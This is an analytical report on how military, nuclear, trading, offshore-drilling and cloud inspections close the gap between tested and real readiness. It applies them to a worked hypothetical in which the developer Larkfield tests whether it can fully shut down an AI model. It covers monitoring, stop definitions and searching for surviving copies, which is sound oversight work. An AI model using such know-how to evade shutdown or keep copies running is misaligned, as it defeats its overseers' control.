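The scores were still getting worse in 2023, more than three years after the change in notice, according to Defense News' *Fleet's material condition keeps getting worse, new INSURV report says* (2023). Short notice may have slowed the decline, but there is no sign that it reversed it. A fault that takes two months to repair in a dockyard stops a ship from sailing for those two months, however the Navy found it.

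### What the inspectors missed at Minot

Nuclear surety inspections check that a unit can handle nuclear weapons safely, securely and reliably. On 29 and 30 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Four groups should have checked the missiles before the flight but did not follow the procedure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. Minot had once used orange cones and several placards to distinguish nuclear from non-nuclear missiles, but by August 2007 it used a single sheet of paper.

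Inspectors had regularly examined the steps that went wrong. The Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008) found that bomber units had stopped formally recording who had custody of a weapon each time it moved, and assumed that custody had not changed unless the weapon was due to leave the base. The board, which advises the Pentagon, could not find an inspection report in which inspectors had questioned this.

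The Air Force's inspectors hardly became stricter in the following months. Units passed 20 of the 21 inspections between September 2007 and April 2008. Inspectors from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency outside the Air Force, took part and thought that five of the units should have failed, but only the Air Force's rating counted. The board itself had seen confusion and questionable practices in bomber units weeks after the incident, which supports the agency's view, though its inspectors could have been too harsh.

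Minot's own bomb wing had its next full inspection in May 2008, when more than 140 inspectors spent nearly ten days there, according to Air Combat Command's *Defense Nuclear Surety Inspection conducted at Minot* (2008). Inspections were due every 18 months, but the previous one had been almost two years earlier, in June 2006. An anonymous blog post, *Back in the Barrel* (2008), reports that the wing failed, with five major security violations and six lesser problems, and that inspectors returned in August. The inspectors had probably looked harder, so the failure doesn't mean that the wing had got worse since the incident, and an increase in failures may have meant that the inspections were improving. The Washington Times (2009) also reported that stricter inspections had revealed further problems, and that the missile wing at Malmstrom in Montana had failed in late 2008.

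The Defense Science Board gave several reasons for the weak inspections. Inspectors needed no formal qualification, and the Air Force offered them no formal course. Some thought their job included teaching the people they were grading, which could make them too sympathetic. From 1992 to 1996, the Air Force also stopped testing whether bomber wings could prepare for a nuclear mission within a time limit. It then resumed the tests, but half as often as before. To fill the gap, inspectors added some of the same tasks, untimed, to surety inspections. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the study, told senators that the inspections no longer really demonstrated operational readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

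The board was much happier with the Navy's inspections of submarine crews. A dozen or so well-qualified inspectors visited each crew every 15 months, and every fault they reported had to cite a specific rule. Inspectors from the Navy and the outside agency covered different areas and wrote a joint report, so the Navy could not ignore the outsiders' findings. However, the board relied partly on interviews with Navy personnel. It also looked less closely at submarines because nobody had complained, though a lenient regime might produce few complaints too.

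By about three and a half years after the incident, the Air Force was inspecting units so often that they had neither the time nor the people to correct the faults inspectors found, as Kristensen explains in *Defense Science Board*, an analysis of a later study by the board. In Europe, 80 or 90 inspectors might examine a unit of fewer than 150 people. The board warned that satisfying inspectors had begun to compete with being ready for the mission. It saw progress in how seriously units took nuclear work, but Kristensen points out that it gave little detail on whether they had become more proficient.

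### Cheating at Malmstrom and the Air Force's reform

In 2013, Malmstrom's missile wing failed another surety inspection because of errors in one of several exercises. Defense Daily reported that one bad exercise was enough to fail the whole inspection, so good results in the others could not hide the errors. The general in charge insisted that the wing could still do its job and that the inspections "are designed to be tough to pass".

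In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at the same base had cheated on their monthly proficiency exams. Investigators discovered the cheating by accident during an inquiry into illegal drugs. The Air Force suspended 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch officers. The pass mark was 90 per cent, and many of these officers could probably have passed honestly. But commanders used exam scores to decide whom to promote, and Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, concluded that the officers had cheated because they felt they needed 100 per cent. The Air Force later switched to marking the exams as pass or fail, which removed much of the reason to cheat.

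The Air Force had already begun a wider reform in 2013 to stop units from making themselves look better just for inspections. Each wing would inspect itself all year round instead of preparing for one huge inspection every few years. Headquarters would check the wing's findings through samples and visits over about two years. This fits the board's view that a commander should know the unit's condition and that outsiders should confirm or correct the commander's assessment. However, a wing's inspectors work for the commander whose unit they are grading, so they may soften bad news as the Army's evaluators did.

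In January 2026, the Air Force announced that it was bringing back no-notice combat readiness inspections (Slayton, 2026, *Air Force to bring back 'no-notice' combat readiness inspections*). Its vice chief of staff, Lieutenant General Scott Pleus, said that if a unit fails, "that is a commander's fault". Blaming the commander gives units as strong a reason to hide problems as to stay ready. The announcement suggests that leaders no longer thought self-inspection was enough, but it included no figures showing whether the 2013 reform had worked.

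### Russia's snap inspections

In February 2013, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, revived the Soviet practice of snap inspections. Units received an alert without warning, left their bases and travelled to distant training grounds. After the first inspection, the chief of the general staff publicly criticised units for handling the alert slowly and armoured vehicle crews for driving poorly. An inspection in eastern Russia that July involved about 160,000 troops. Russian officials later reported better results, but the ministry was assessing its own forces.

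The inspections also had other uses. In February 2014, Russia held one with about 150,000 troops while it was seizing Crimea. An exercise that large puts pressure on neighbours and makes real troop movements harder to recognise, so its organisers may not care much about measuring readiness accurately.

Russian forces spent months gathering near the border before the full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so it hardly mattered how quickly they could leave their bases, which was what the snap inspections tested best. Columns heading for Kyiv ran short of fuel and food, many vehicles broke down, and Russia withdrew from the Kyiv region by early April. A unit can reach a training ground quickly and still be unable to supply itself for weeks under attack.

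The failure at Kyiv had other causes too. Russia's leaders expected little resistance and told many units about the invasion very late, and the Ukrainians fought hard. A well-prepared army might also have failed with that plan. We also don't know how Russian units would have performed without nine years of snap inspections. But the case shows that surprise inspections, even very large ones, are not enough by themselves to make an army ready for war.

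### What the more successful cases had in common

| Inspection | Who inspects | Notice | Is the whole task performed? | What follows a poor result | Evidence of later improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO tactical evaluations | Teams from several countries | None to many months | Most of it, for a few days | The unit may not be certified for NATO duty | No public series of results |
| Army combat training centres | Resident opponents and observers | Long | Nearly all of it, for up to two weeks | Detailed feedback, but no automatic change of rating | Commanders' opinions |
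| Navy ship inspections | A board outside the ship's crew | Long until 2019, then minimal | No, equipment only | A report to Congress, and repairs if there is time | Scores kept falling |
| Air Force nuclear surety inspections, 2007–08 | The Air Force, with outsiders whose verdict didn't count | Known cycle of 18 months | Many steps, without time limits | Another inspection | Progress, but little detail on proficiency |
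| Navy submarine crews' nuclear inspections | Navy specialists and outsiders together | Known cycle of 15 months | Technical work, with a separate test of operations | A report to the crew's squadron and group | Favourable interviews |
| Russian snap inspections | The defence ministry | Very short | Alert, movement and some firing | Public criticism | Officials' own claims, then a poor performance in 2022 |

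Top Gun is not in the table because nobody used it to grade units, but it is the only case here with a clear improvement in combat. Its students knew when their course would start, so surprise can't explain their success. They faced opponents who flew differently from their own side, learned from people who had fought the real enemy, and went back to squadrons where they could use and teach what they had learned. Units that trained at the Army's centres also faced realistic opponents, but some of their leaders moved on before they could correct their mistakes.

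The submarine inspections also used inspectors who knew the work well, and they were frequent enough to show whether a crew had corrected its faults. Short notice mainly makes a result more accurate. To narrow the gap, a unit also needs a demanding test, competent judges whose verdict has consequences, and time for the same people to fix what went wrong and try again.

The evidence for this is thin. The Vietnam comparison had something like a control group, but the two services also used different missiles and rotated their pilots differently. The submarine evidence is mostly favourable opinions, and none of the other regimes had a comparable group that went without the inspection. In 2019 the Navy could easily have gathered better evidence by randomly assigning ships to long or short notice, comparing their scores, and inspecting them all again three years later. The first comparison would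 have shown how much preparation was inflating the scores, and the second whether short notice had led crews to keep their ships in better condition.

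## Which civilian tests of emergency stops narrowed the gap

Many civilian organisations also depend on abilities they seldom use. Brokers must be able to halt faulty trading software, oil companies to seal an out-of-control well, guards at nuclear plants to hold off attackers, and cloud companies to cope when a data centre fails. Their tests resemble an AI shutdown more closely than a tank battle does.

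### Knight Capital and the rules for trading software

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost control of its own software. The software made 4 million trades while processing 212 small customer orders, and Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it. The firm lost more than $460 million.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to Power Peg, a program that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight moved the function that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without checking whether the program still worked. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the exchanges, but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that once switched on Power Peg,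 so on 1 August the eighth server started the old program, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected when an order was complete.

Knight's staff could have noticed the problem before the market opened at 9.30. From 8.01, an internal system sent them 97 emails about an error involving Power Peg, but Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and could not block orders.

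Knight also had no procedure for halting the faulty system. Its engineers looked for the fault while the servers stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. Knight would have lost much less money if it had disconnected all eight servers before looking for the cause.

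The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, before the loss. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply. Knight's compliance department listed the company's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the company met the rule. But it did not consider what would happen if the order-sending system malfunctioned, and the SEC later found that Knight lacked adequate controls against either kind of order.

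In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the certificate. Because of a drafting error, it mentioned only "processes" for complying with the rule. But according to the SEC, the chief executive mistakenly believed that the controls did comply, as did the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements for the chief executive. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

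Knight already had reason to check its systems more thoroughly after a smaller accident in October 2011. It had rehearsed its disaster recovery over a weekend, using test data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed the system involved and added a line to its checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could also send bad orders. The accident also shows that a drill should include confirming that everything is back to normal.

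Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, but that review came after the loss.

A more specific EU rule has, since January 2018, required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. But firms still assess their own compliance each year, and their senior management approves the result. Neither the American nor the European rules require a firm to show an outsider that it can stop within a set time.

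A kill function would also have helped Knight less than the name suggests. It cancels orders that are still waiting, but Knight's losses came from orders that had already gone through. The servers would have kept sending new orders until somebody disconnected them. Similarly, if an AI deployer cancels an agent's queued jobs without stopping the agent, the agent can keep adding new ones.

### Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer

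On 20 April 2010, oil and gas rose up a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves for closing the well, sat on the seabed below. Its last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades meant to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. If the rig lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure, an automatic system called the deadman should have closed the blades.

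The US Chemical Safety Board published its analysis of the failure in 2014. The deadman had two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, and either could trigger the blades. Faulty wiring in the blue pod had drained a battery, so that pod could not work. In the yellow pod, a wiring error made the two coils of an essential valve work against each other. That pod should have failed as well, but one of its batteries was also flat, so only one coil got power and the valve opened.

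The blades probably started to close because two faults cancelled each other out. But pressure had bent the drill pipe off-centre, and the blades punctured it without cutting it completely or sealing the well. Other investigators thought the blades closed only two days later, and the CSB could not rule this out. The wiring faults are less open to dispute because engineers found them when they took the equipment apart.

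The crew had to test the blowout preventer every week, but a weekly test could close the blades at low pressure. In an emergency, the deadman used a separate high-pressure function. No rule required a test of that function or of the deadman itself, although a study for the offshore regulator had pointed out in 2003 that a fault in such a system would first show up when it failed in an emergency. The manufacturer's factory procedure would have exposed the wiring faults in both pods. The CSB found no record that anyone had tested the miswired valve.

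An outside firm had assessed the rig in the weeks before the accident. Its recommendations included repainting, dealing with corrosion, replacing missing valve handles and recertifying one type of valve in the blowout preventer. This was a useful check of the equipment's condition, but nobody had asked the firm to establish whether the rig could seal a well in an emergency.

The task had also changed, because for most of the drilling the crew used a thicker pipe than the blades could reliably cut. The rig's owner, Transocean, had a workaround that used a different set of blades to cut the pipe first, but the deadman could not perform both steps. The blades had cut the thicker pipe once, in 2003, but one success is weak evidence that something will work every time, and it may be worse than having no success at all if it persuades people to stop worrying.

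After the disaster, the regulator required rigs to test the deadman on deck and again on the wellhead, and to have an independent third party verify that the blades could cut the pipe in use. Both requirements addressed real gaps, but the CSB warned that a preventer with the same wiring faults could still pass the new deadman test.

The deadman has four electronic modules, two in each pod, and any one of them can complete the sequence. Suppose each module works 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A test of the whole system then succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but all four modules work only 24 per cent of the time. A crew that sees the blades close cannot tell whether the system has three spare modules or none. To find out, the crew has to test each module with the others switched off, as the manufacturer did in its factory.

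Britain, Norway and Australia all require third-party verification offshore. The CSB also favoured it, but only if the regulator stays involved, warning that it could otherwise mean that "a company pays another company to tell them they are operating safely".

American rules on this have changed with each administration. A 2016 rule relied on verifiers approved by the regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) revised that provision and the rules on testing blowout preventers. In 2023, BSEE said the 2019 changes had weakened safety. It wanted companies to submit their verifiers' qualifications with each permit application, report equipment failures to the government and start analysing those failures within 90 days. Companies also had to send certain test results within 72 hours if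 no inspector could attend the test, according to the National Law Review. In 2026, BSEE proposed revising the rules on failure data, deadlines and verifiers' qualifications again.

It is hard to tell how much safer any of this has made drilling. Large blowouts are so rare that several years without one prove little, and broader reporting rules can raise the number of reported failures even while the equipment improves.

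### Testing a valve without closing it

Refineries and chemical plants have emergency valves that stay open for years and must close within seconds if something goes wrong. A full proof test closes the valve completely, which usually means halting the plant, so operators tend to wait for a planned maintenance stop. Between these stops they can run a partial test, which closes the valve perhaps a tenth or a fifth of the way and then reopens it. This shows that the valve isn't stuck and that the mechanism that moves it has power, but not that the valve can close all the way or that it won't leak once closed.

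Suppose a valve develops a hidden fault once in 25 years on average, and the plant stops for a full test every four years. By the hidden-fault formula, the valve is out of order about 8 per cent of the time. If the operator adds monthly partial tests that find 60 per cent of faults, this falls to 3.2 per cent. Partial tests are therefore worth doing, but running them daily would only reduce the figure to 3.1 per cent, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults that they cannot find. Similarly, a nightly shutdown test on a few spare servers cannot reduce the risk from faults that it does not detect.

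A badly chosen test can also hide a fault that it ought to reveal. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, technicians tested an important high-level alarm every six months, usually by pushing up its float with a metal rod. The float had a defect that probably stopped it from working properly, but the alarm still passed these tests, and it did not sound when the vessel overfilled. The manufacturer's method of raising the liquid to see whether the alarm sounded would have tested the float too. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it tests its alerts by sending one by hand, which shows that the pager works but not that the monitoring would detect a misbehaving agent.

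Some tests damage the equipment. Cutting a drill pipe can ruin the blades, so drillers test them by closing them with no pipe in the way and rely on the factory's results for whether they can cut one. A full test of an AI shutdown may lose the developer business, but it does no physical damage.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged mock attacks on nuclear power plants since 1991. The attackers try to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment to damage the reactor, while a team of the plant's guards tries to stop them. A second team of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

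In the early years, the NRC tested each plant's defences about once every eight years and gave up to 12 months' notice. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) examined the reports of all 80 evaluations up to September 2001. In at least 45 of them, the plant had added guards, training or barriers beforehand, and in 10 of those 45 (22 per cent) it failed to stop the mock attackers at least once. Plants that used only their normal defences failed in 19 of the other 35 evaluations (54 per cent).

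This is unusually direct evidence of how preparation can affect a test result. The comparison isn't perfect, since plants chose whether to prepare, and an NRC official told GAO that more of them had added guards than the reports mentioned. By the official's count, plants in 52 of the first 55 evaluations had used an average of 80 per cent more guards than their security plans called for. Some of the 35 plants had therefore probably prepared too, and completely unprepared plants might have failed even more often.

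After the visit, a plant could send the extra guards home, and the NRC could not object because those guards had never been part of the security plan. The Department of Energy, which runs similar exercises at its own nuclear sites, also gave up to a year's notice and let sites strengthen their defences. But any improvement a site made for an exercise became a permanent part of its plan, and inspectors returned to check. From November 2000 the NRC stopped plants from adding guards or barriers for an exercise, but it held only eight more before suspending the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

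The plants' own reports were much more favorable. None of the 104 plants reported a security problem in its quarterly self-assessments for 2001, 2002 or the first half of 2003, though they had to report only the most serious problems, so lesser ones could have gone unreported. The NRC's ratings could also be generous. It rated one plant as meeting its security objectives even though an inspector had found a guard asleep on duty for more than half an hour. The NRC (2003) complained to Congress that GAO had misrepresented the current high level of security at the plants.

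The programme returned in late 2004 and was much tougher. The NRC now visited every three years, assumed a larger attacking force, used attackers trained in military tactics, and replaced rubber guns with lasers that registered hits. It gave plants 8 to 12 weeks' notice of the date. At one plant where GAO watched the exercises, some attackers got inside the protected area in all three, and in two they may have reached their targets. The NRC kept inspectors on site until the plant had installed more equipment, and ordered another inspection. The owner spent $37 million on improvements in six months, and the plant passed the new inspection.

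Recent failure rates are much lower. *POWER* magazine counted one failure in 23 exercises in 2014. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, guards defended their plants effectively in 30 of 33 exercises in 2025, while one result was marginal and two were ineffective. At most two of that year's 18 inspections (11 per cent) included a failure, compared with 36 per cent from 1991 to 2001.

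The test became harder and plants failed it less often, which is good evidence that they became better at defending themselves. But the NRC also changed its definition of failure, and plants had time to learn what to expect from an exercise. GAO noticed that the mock attacks usually came soon after the agreed period began, and that observers from other plants attended. An exercise also ended as soon as the guards stopped the attackers, so strong outer defences could leave the inner ones untested.

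Even Lyman (2026), one of the NRC's sharpest critics, agrees in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that security has improved significantly. He puts the recent failure rate at 5 to 10 per cent of plants a year. For the early period he gives a higher figure than GAO's, 27 failures among the 57 plants evaluated by 1998. The two counts are hard to reconcile because together they imply only two failures in the last 23 evaluations. Plants may have started to prepare better, or Lyman and GAO may have defined failure differently.

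The NRC is now giving up much of what made the results informative. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commissioners' decision that, after the inspection cycle ending in 2028, the agency will only observe a single exercise that the plant runs itself. The NRC will still choose the target, but it will stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective". *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) quotes Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, arguing that plants know their own buildings best and that both sides learn more when nobody is trying to win.

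Groom has a point about learning, since the Army's evaluators also gave franker criticism when it stayed out of the formal report. But without labels, outsiders will find it much harder to see whether plants are getting better or worse, and a plant that provides its own mock attackers has an interest in their losing. Lyman objects that the nuclear industry proposed much the same arrangement before 2001, and that an NRC team leader dismissed it then as rubber-stamping.

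### Planned failures at Google and Netflix

Cloud companies deliberately break their own systems. Since 2006, Google has held regular exercises in which staff simulate a disaster that cuts off an office or a data centre, and sometimes actually switch systems off. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, described some of the results in *ACM Queue* in 2012. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the conference call on time. In the next, more than a hundred people tried to join a call that had room for 40. During another call, one participant put everybody else on hold.

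These faults had nothing to do with software, and testing the servers would not have exposed them. They are also cheap to fix once found. In another exercise, staff had to buy fuel for a data centre's generators but did not know how to get emergency spending approved, and one employee offered to use a personal credit card. An AI developer could have the same trouble at night if its engineers don't know who may approve a shutdown.

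Netflix tests its systems more often and less formally. Its program Chaos Monkey switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are available to fix any problems. In July 2012, Netflix reported that the program had switched off more than 65,000 servers in a year. Usually nobody noticed, but the tests continued to reveal unexpected problems.

This still left larger failures untested. On Christmas Eve 2012, a fault at Amazon, which hosted Netflix's service, cut off many Netflix customers for hours. Netflix then built a way to move customers from one region's data centres to another's, and began rehearsing the loss of a whole region. When Amazon had another serious outage in the same region in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited the rehearsals.

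Netflix's handling of a real outage is encouraging, but the two outages involved different Amazon services, and Netflix had redesigned its systems between them, so the rehearsals may have mattered less than the redesign. Both companies also chose which stories to publish, and neither published a failure rate that outsiders could follow from year to year.

### How strong the evidence is

The regimes below are ranked by the strength of the evidence that their tests narrowed the gap, strongest first. A low rank means there is little such evidence, not that the tests failed to narrow it.

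| Regime | Best evidence that the gap narrowed | Main weakness of that evidence | What an AI developer could copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nuclear mock attacks | Fewer failures against stronger attackers | Changed definitions, and plants learned the format | Outsiders who choose the scenario, and a repeat test after a failure |
| 2. Planned failures in cloud computing | Faults found and fixed, and a real outage handled well | The companies' own selected accounts | Frequent tests on live systems, including the people who approve decisions |
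| 3. Offshore blowout preventers | New tests of functions that nobody had to test before | Real emergencies are too rare to show a trend | A separate test of each backup |
| 4. Trading controls | A penalty for a firm whose controls failed | Firms still largely assess themselves | Automatic limits that work without waiting for a person |

The nuclear regime comes first because an outside body ran the same kind of test for decades and published the results. It also had most of the features that helped in the military cases. It is the best model for testing whether a developer could stop agents that resist, because its guards face people who are trying to beat them, while most of the other tests here involve equipment that fails by accident.

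The cloud exercises are the closest technical match because they involve the same kinds of servers, software and on-call engineers, but they aim to keep services running rather than stop them. Netflix builds software that replaces any server that stops, and a developer has to override this kind of software to shut down a model. A company that is very good at keeping its services running may therefore find it harder to turn one off, and a customer can learn little about whether it can do so from its record of surviving failures.

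The trading and offshore cases are more useful for the faults they exposed than for the rules that followed. Knight's technician missed one server out of eight, much as OpenAI's staff missed a checkpoint in July 2026. The blowout preventer's two pods are like two ways an AI developer could stop a model, such as sending a stop command and withdrawing passwords. If the developer always uses both at once, one of them could be broken for years without anyone noticing.

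Some industrial safety standards specify a device that fails less than once in 100 attempts. The CSB thought this very hard to achieve if failures by the person pressing the button also count, because people in an emergency have many other demands on their attention. Knight's staff had 97 emails and a screen full of unusual trades, yet they took 45 minutes to stop the orders. An automatic limit could have blocked the orders while they worked out what had gone wrong.

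## Testing an AI shutdown path

A developer can test a shutdown claim in six steps. The developer lists where the model runs, defines what counts as stopped, chooses an exercise, times each stage, has an outsider look for copies still running, and publishes the result with an expiry date.

Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, has 400 staff and earns $50,000 an hour from one model. The model runs on Larkfield's own servers and through a cloud partner's service. The company tells customers that it can shut the model down completely within 90 minutes, but it has never tried.

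### Listing where the model runs

The quickest way to make the list is to ask the head of each team what that team runs. This takes a day or two but misses whatever the heads have forgotten or never knew about. Two people who have not seen that list can check it by making a second one from hosting bills and machine records, which takes about a week. If the lists differ, at least one is incomplete.

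Larkfield's team heads name 40 places where the model or one of its checkpoints runs. The second list has 36 places, including 32 that the heads had named. The four they missed are two research projects that use old checkpoints, a copy for testing software updates, and a copy in a contractor's account. The other eight places they named are at the cloud partner, whose bills don't show which model each machine runs.

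Larkfield now knows of 44 places and can estimate how many it is still missing. The heads missed four of the 36 places on the second list, or one in nine. If they missed the same share at the cloud partner, it has nine places, and Larkfield knows of only eight. Biologists estimate fish populations similarly, by comparing two catches. Larkfield's estimate may well be too low, because the heads probably know less about the partner's machines than about their own.

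The list should also show where the company keeps its saved checkpoints, of which Larkfield has 210, and who can load them.

### Defining "stopped" and setting a time limit

Larkfield's first definition is "the model is off". Its head of security separately asks the on-call engineer and the cloud partner's duty manager whether the model would be off if it had stopped answering customers but an overnight evaluation was still running. The engineer says no, and the manager says yes. This disagreement could lead one of them to stop work too early in an emergency, and discovering it in advance takes almost no effort.

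Under the second definition, a system is shut down when no copy or checkpoint handles any request from customers or staff, someone has cancelled the jobs that agents had queued, and nothing restarts for an hour. A looser definition would be cheaper to test, since the extra hour alone costs up to $50,000 in sales, but the test would miss software that restarts a program after 20 minutes.

The time limit should depend on how much harm the model could do before it stops. Larkfield's riskiest agents place orders with its customers' suppliers, and the company estimates that staff could cancel nearly all bad orders within two hours. It keeps the 90-minute limit and starts the clock when the misbehaviour begins, because starting it at the alert would leave out any delay in noticing. It allows 15 minutes for noticing, 15 for deciding what to do, 30 for stopping the model and 30 for confirming that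 it has stopped.

### Choosing an exercise

Larkfield can choose among four kinds of exercise.

| Exercise | What happens | Cost | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Nine people talk through a shutdown for two hours | 18 hours of staff time | Nobody knows who should call the cloud partner |
| Test of one part | Every night, a program starts a copy on spare servers and stops it | $40 a night | The copy keeps running or restarts |
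| Live stop of a limited service | Staff stop the model for 5 per cent of customers for half an hour | About $1,250 in sales, and some complaints | Those customers still get answers, or others lose service |
| No-notice stop of the whole path | Staff have to stop everything, at a time they don't know in advance | About $105,000 | A stage takes too long, or a copy survives |

Cheap exercises should come first because they find faults that would waste an expensive one. In the discussion, Larkfield learns that its emergency number for the cloud partner reaches a sales office that closes at six. During the live stop, it learns that some customers' software repeats a refused request hundreds of times a minute, slowing the service for everyone else. The nightly test, like a partial test of an industrial valve, catches some new faults quickly.

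The full test keeps the model off for about three hours, when it would normally bring in $150,000 in sales. Larkfield expects 70 per cent of that business to move to an older model for the night, so it would lose $45,000. Idle research servers cost another $60,000. Four such tests a year would cost about 0.1 per cent of annual sales.

Thirty of Larkfield's customers, mostly hospitals, can't safely lose the model even for three hours. If Larkfield exempts them all, their copies keep running and it hasn't tested a full shutdown. It therefore gives them two months to arrange a backup, then includes a few of them in each test. It warns those customers beforehand, but not its own on-call staff. If a hospital's backup fails during a test, the hospital can get the model back in minutes, which it couldn't count on in a real shutdown.

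Only the chief executive, the outside observer and one manager at the cloud partner know when the test will happen. The observer picks the hour at random, so there is about a three-in-four chance that it will fall outside a 40-hour working week. The test begins when a test agent does something harmless that Larkfield has forbidden. If staff don't notice, or decide not to stop the model, the observer records the failure and orders the next stage, so that the later stages still get tested. The chief executive can call off the test and must stay reachable throughout.

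### Timing each stage

Larkfield's first full test begins at 2.10 on a Sunday morning. The second is three months later, on a Thursday evening.

| Stage | Limit | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing: from the forbidden action to the page | 15 minutes | 6 | 7 |
| Deciding: from the page to the order | 15 minutes | 41 | 9 |
| Carrying out: from the order until the last known copy stops | 30 minutes | 22 | 24 |
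| Confirming: until staff declare the model off | 30 minutes | 35 | 28 |
| Total | 90 minutes | 104 | 68 |

The first test missed the limit by 14 minutes. Most of the delay came from deciding, because the on-call engineer needed approval from a vice-president who slept through four phone calls. If Larkfield had timed only the total, it might have bought faster software for stopping programs, which could have saved a few of the 22 minutes. Larkfield now lets the engineer order a shutdown alone. This change saved 32 minutes in the second test, but it will probably lead to more unnecessary stops.

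Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that both technical staff and leaders be able to start an emergency pause in a possible government AI project. The report's model for emergency messages is CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to get urgent intelligence to the president. According to a declassified CIA report, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. This figure comes from the intelligence agencies themselves, and passing on a message is easier than deciding what to do about it. Still, it suggests that an organisation can save hours by settling in advance who tells whom.

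Timing each stage separately takes little extra work, since the observer can get most of the times from machine logs. But the start and end of each stage have to be defined beforehand, or staff will argue afterwards about whether a phone call at 2.40 was an order or a question.

### Searching for anything still running

Larkfield's staff declare the model off after checking the 44 places on their list. The outsider searches without seeing that list. At each site, including the cloud partner's, the outsider finds out which machines are still busy, what they are running and who is paying for them. In the first test, all the busy machines on Larkfield's own premises are running other models. But at the cloud partner, the ninth place, a copy that the partner set up for a bank's trial is still answering questions. Larkfield therefore fails the test regardless of its speed, and the 35 minutes of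 confirming were only the time staff took to reach the wrong answer.

Finding no running copies of a model is reassuring only if the search would have detected any that existed. To test the search, a colleague of the outsider waits until staff have declared the model off, then starts six small copies under misleading names, and the outsider finds all six.

The main burden of this step is giving outsiders access. Larkfield has to let observers read its machine records and persuade its cloud partner to do the same. It pays the observers $30,000 for each test. They may also need to visit the buildings, since the central records omit any server that never reports to them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, assessed the tools governments would need for a coordinated halt and found no technological hurdle to inspecting data centres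 periodically to check which chips are there. However, inspectors can check only buildings that somebody has disclosed.

### Publishing the result with an expiry date

Larkfield publishes a short notice after each test. In the first, the company reported that it had stopped its model at 44 known places without warning staff. The shutdown took 104 minutes, over the 90-minute limit, and missed one copy at a cloud partner. The notice names the observers and states when the result expires.

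A date alone is not enough, because the system keeps changing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each finding lapse automatically when its key assumptions no longer hold, and that major changes, such as a new release, trigger a fresh review.

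Larkfield's test results expire after 90 days or 25 relevant changes, whichever comes first. They expire immediately if the company adds a new host or replaces the software that starts and stops programs. If each ordinary change has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the shutdown path, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one of 25 changes has broken it. Larkfield makes about two such changes a week, so it needs a full test roughly every three months. A limit of 12 changes would halve the risk to 11 per cent and double the cost of testing. If a test finds a fault that arose soon after the previous test, the expiry limit was too high.

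Publishing the details of a fault can help an attacker who wants to keep a stolen or misused copy running. Larkfield therefore announces a failure at once but waits up to 30 days to describe the fault while it makes repairs. It may lose some customers by announcing failures, but if it published only its successes, readers couldn't tell whether its record was good or just selective.

### What a run of clean tests proves

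Larkfield passes its second test on time, and the outsider finds no surviving copy. This is encouraging, but a shutdown path that fails half the time would still have an even chance of passing any single test.

Suppose a path fails with probability *p* each time, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run that long would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

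1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean tests in a row | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at four tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 months |
| 4 | 53% | 1 year |
| 12 | 22% | 3 years |
| 60 | 5% | 15 years |
| 299 | 1% | 75 years |

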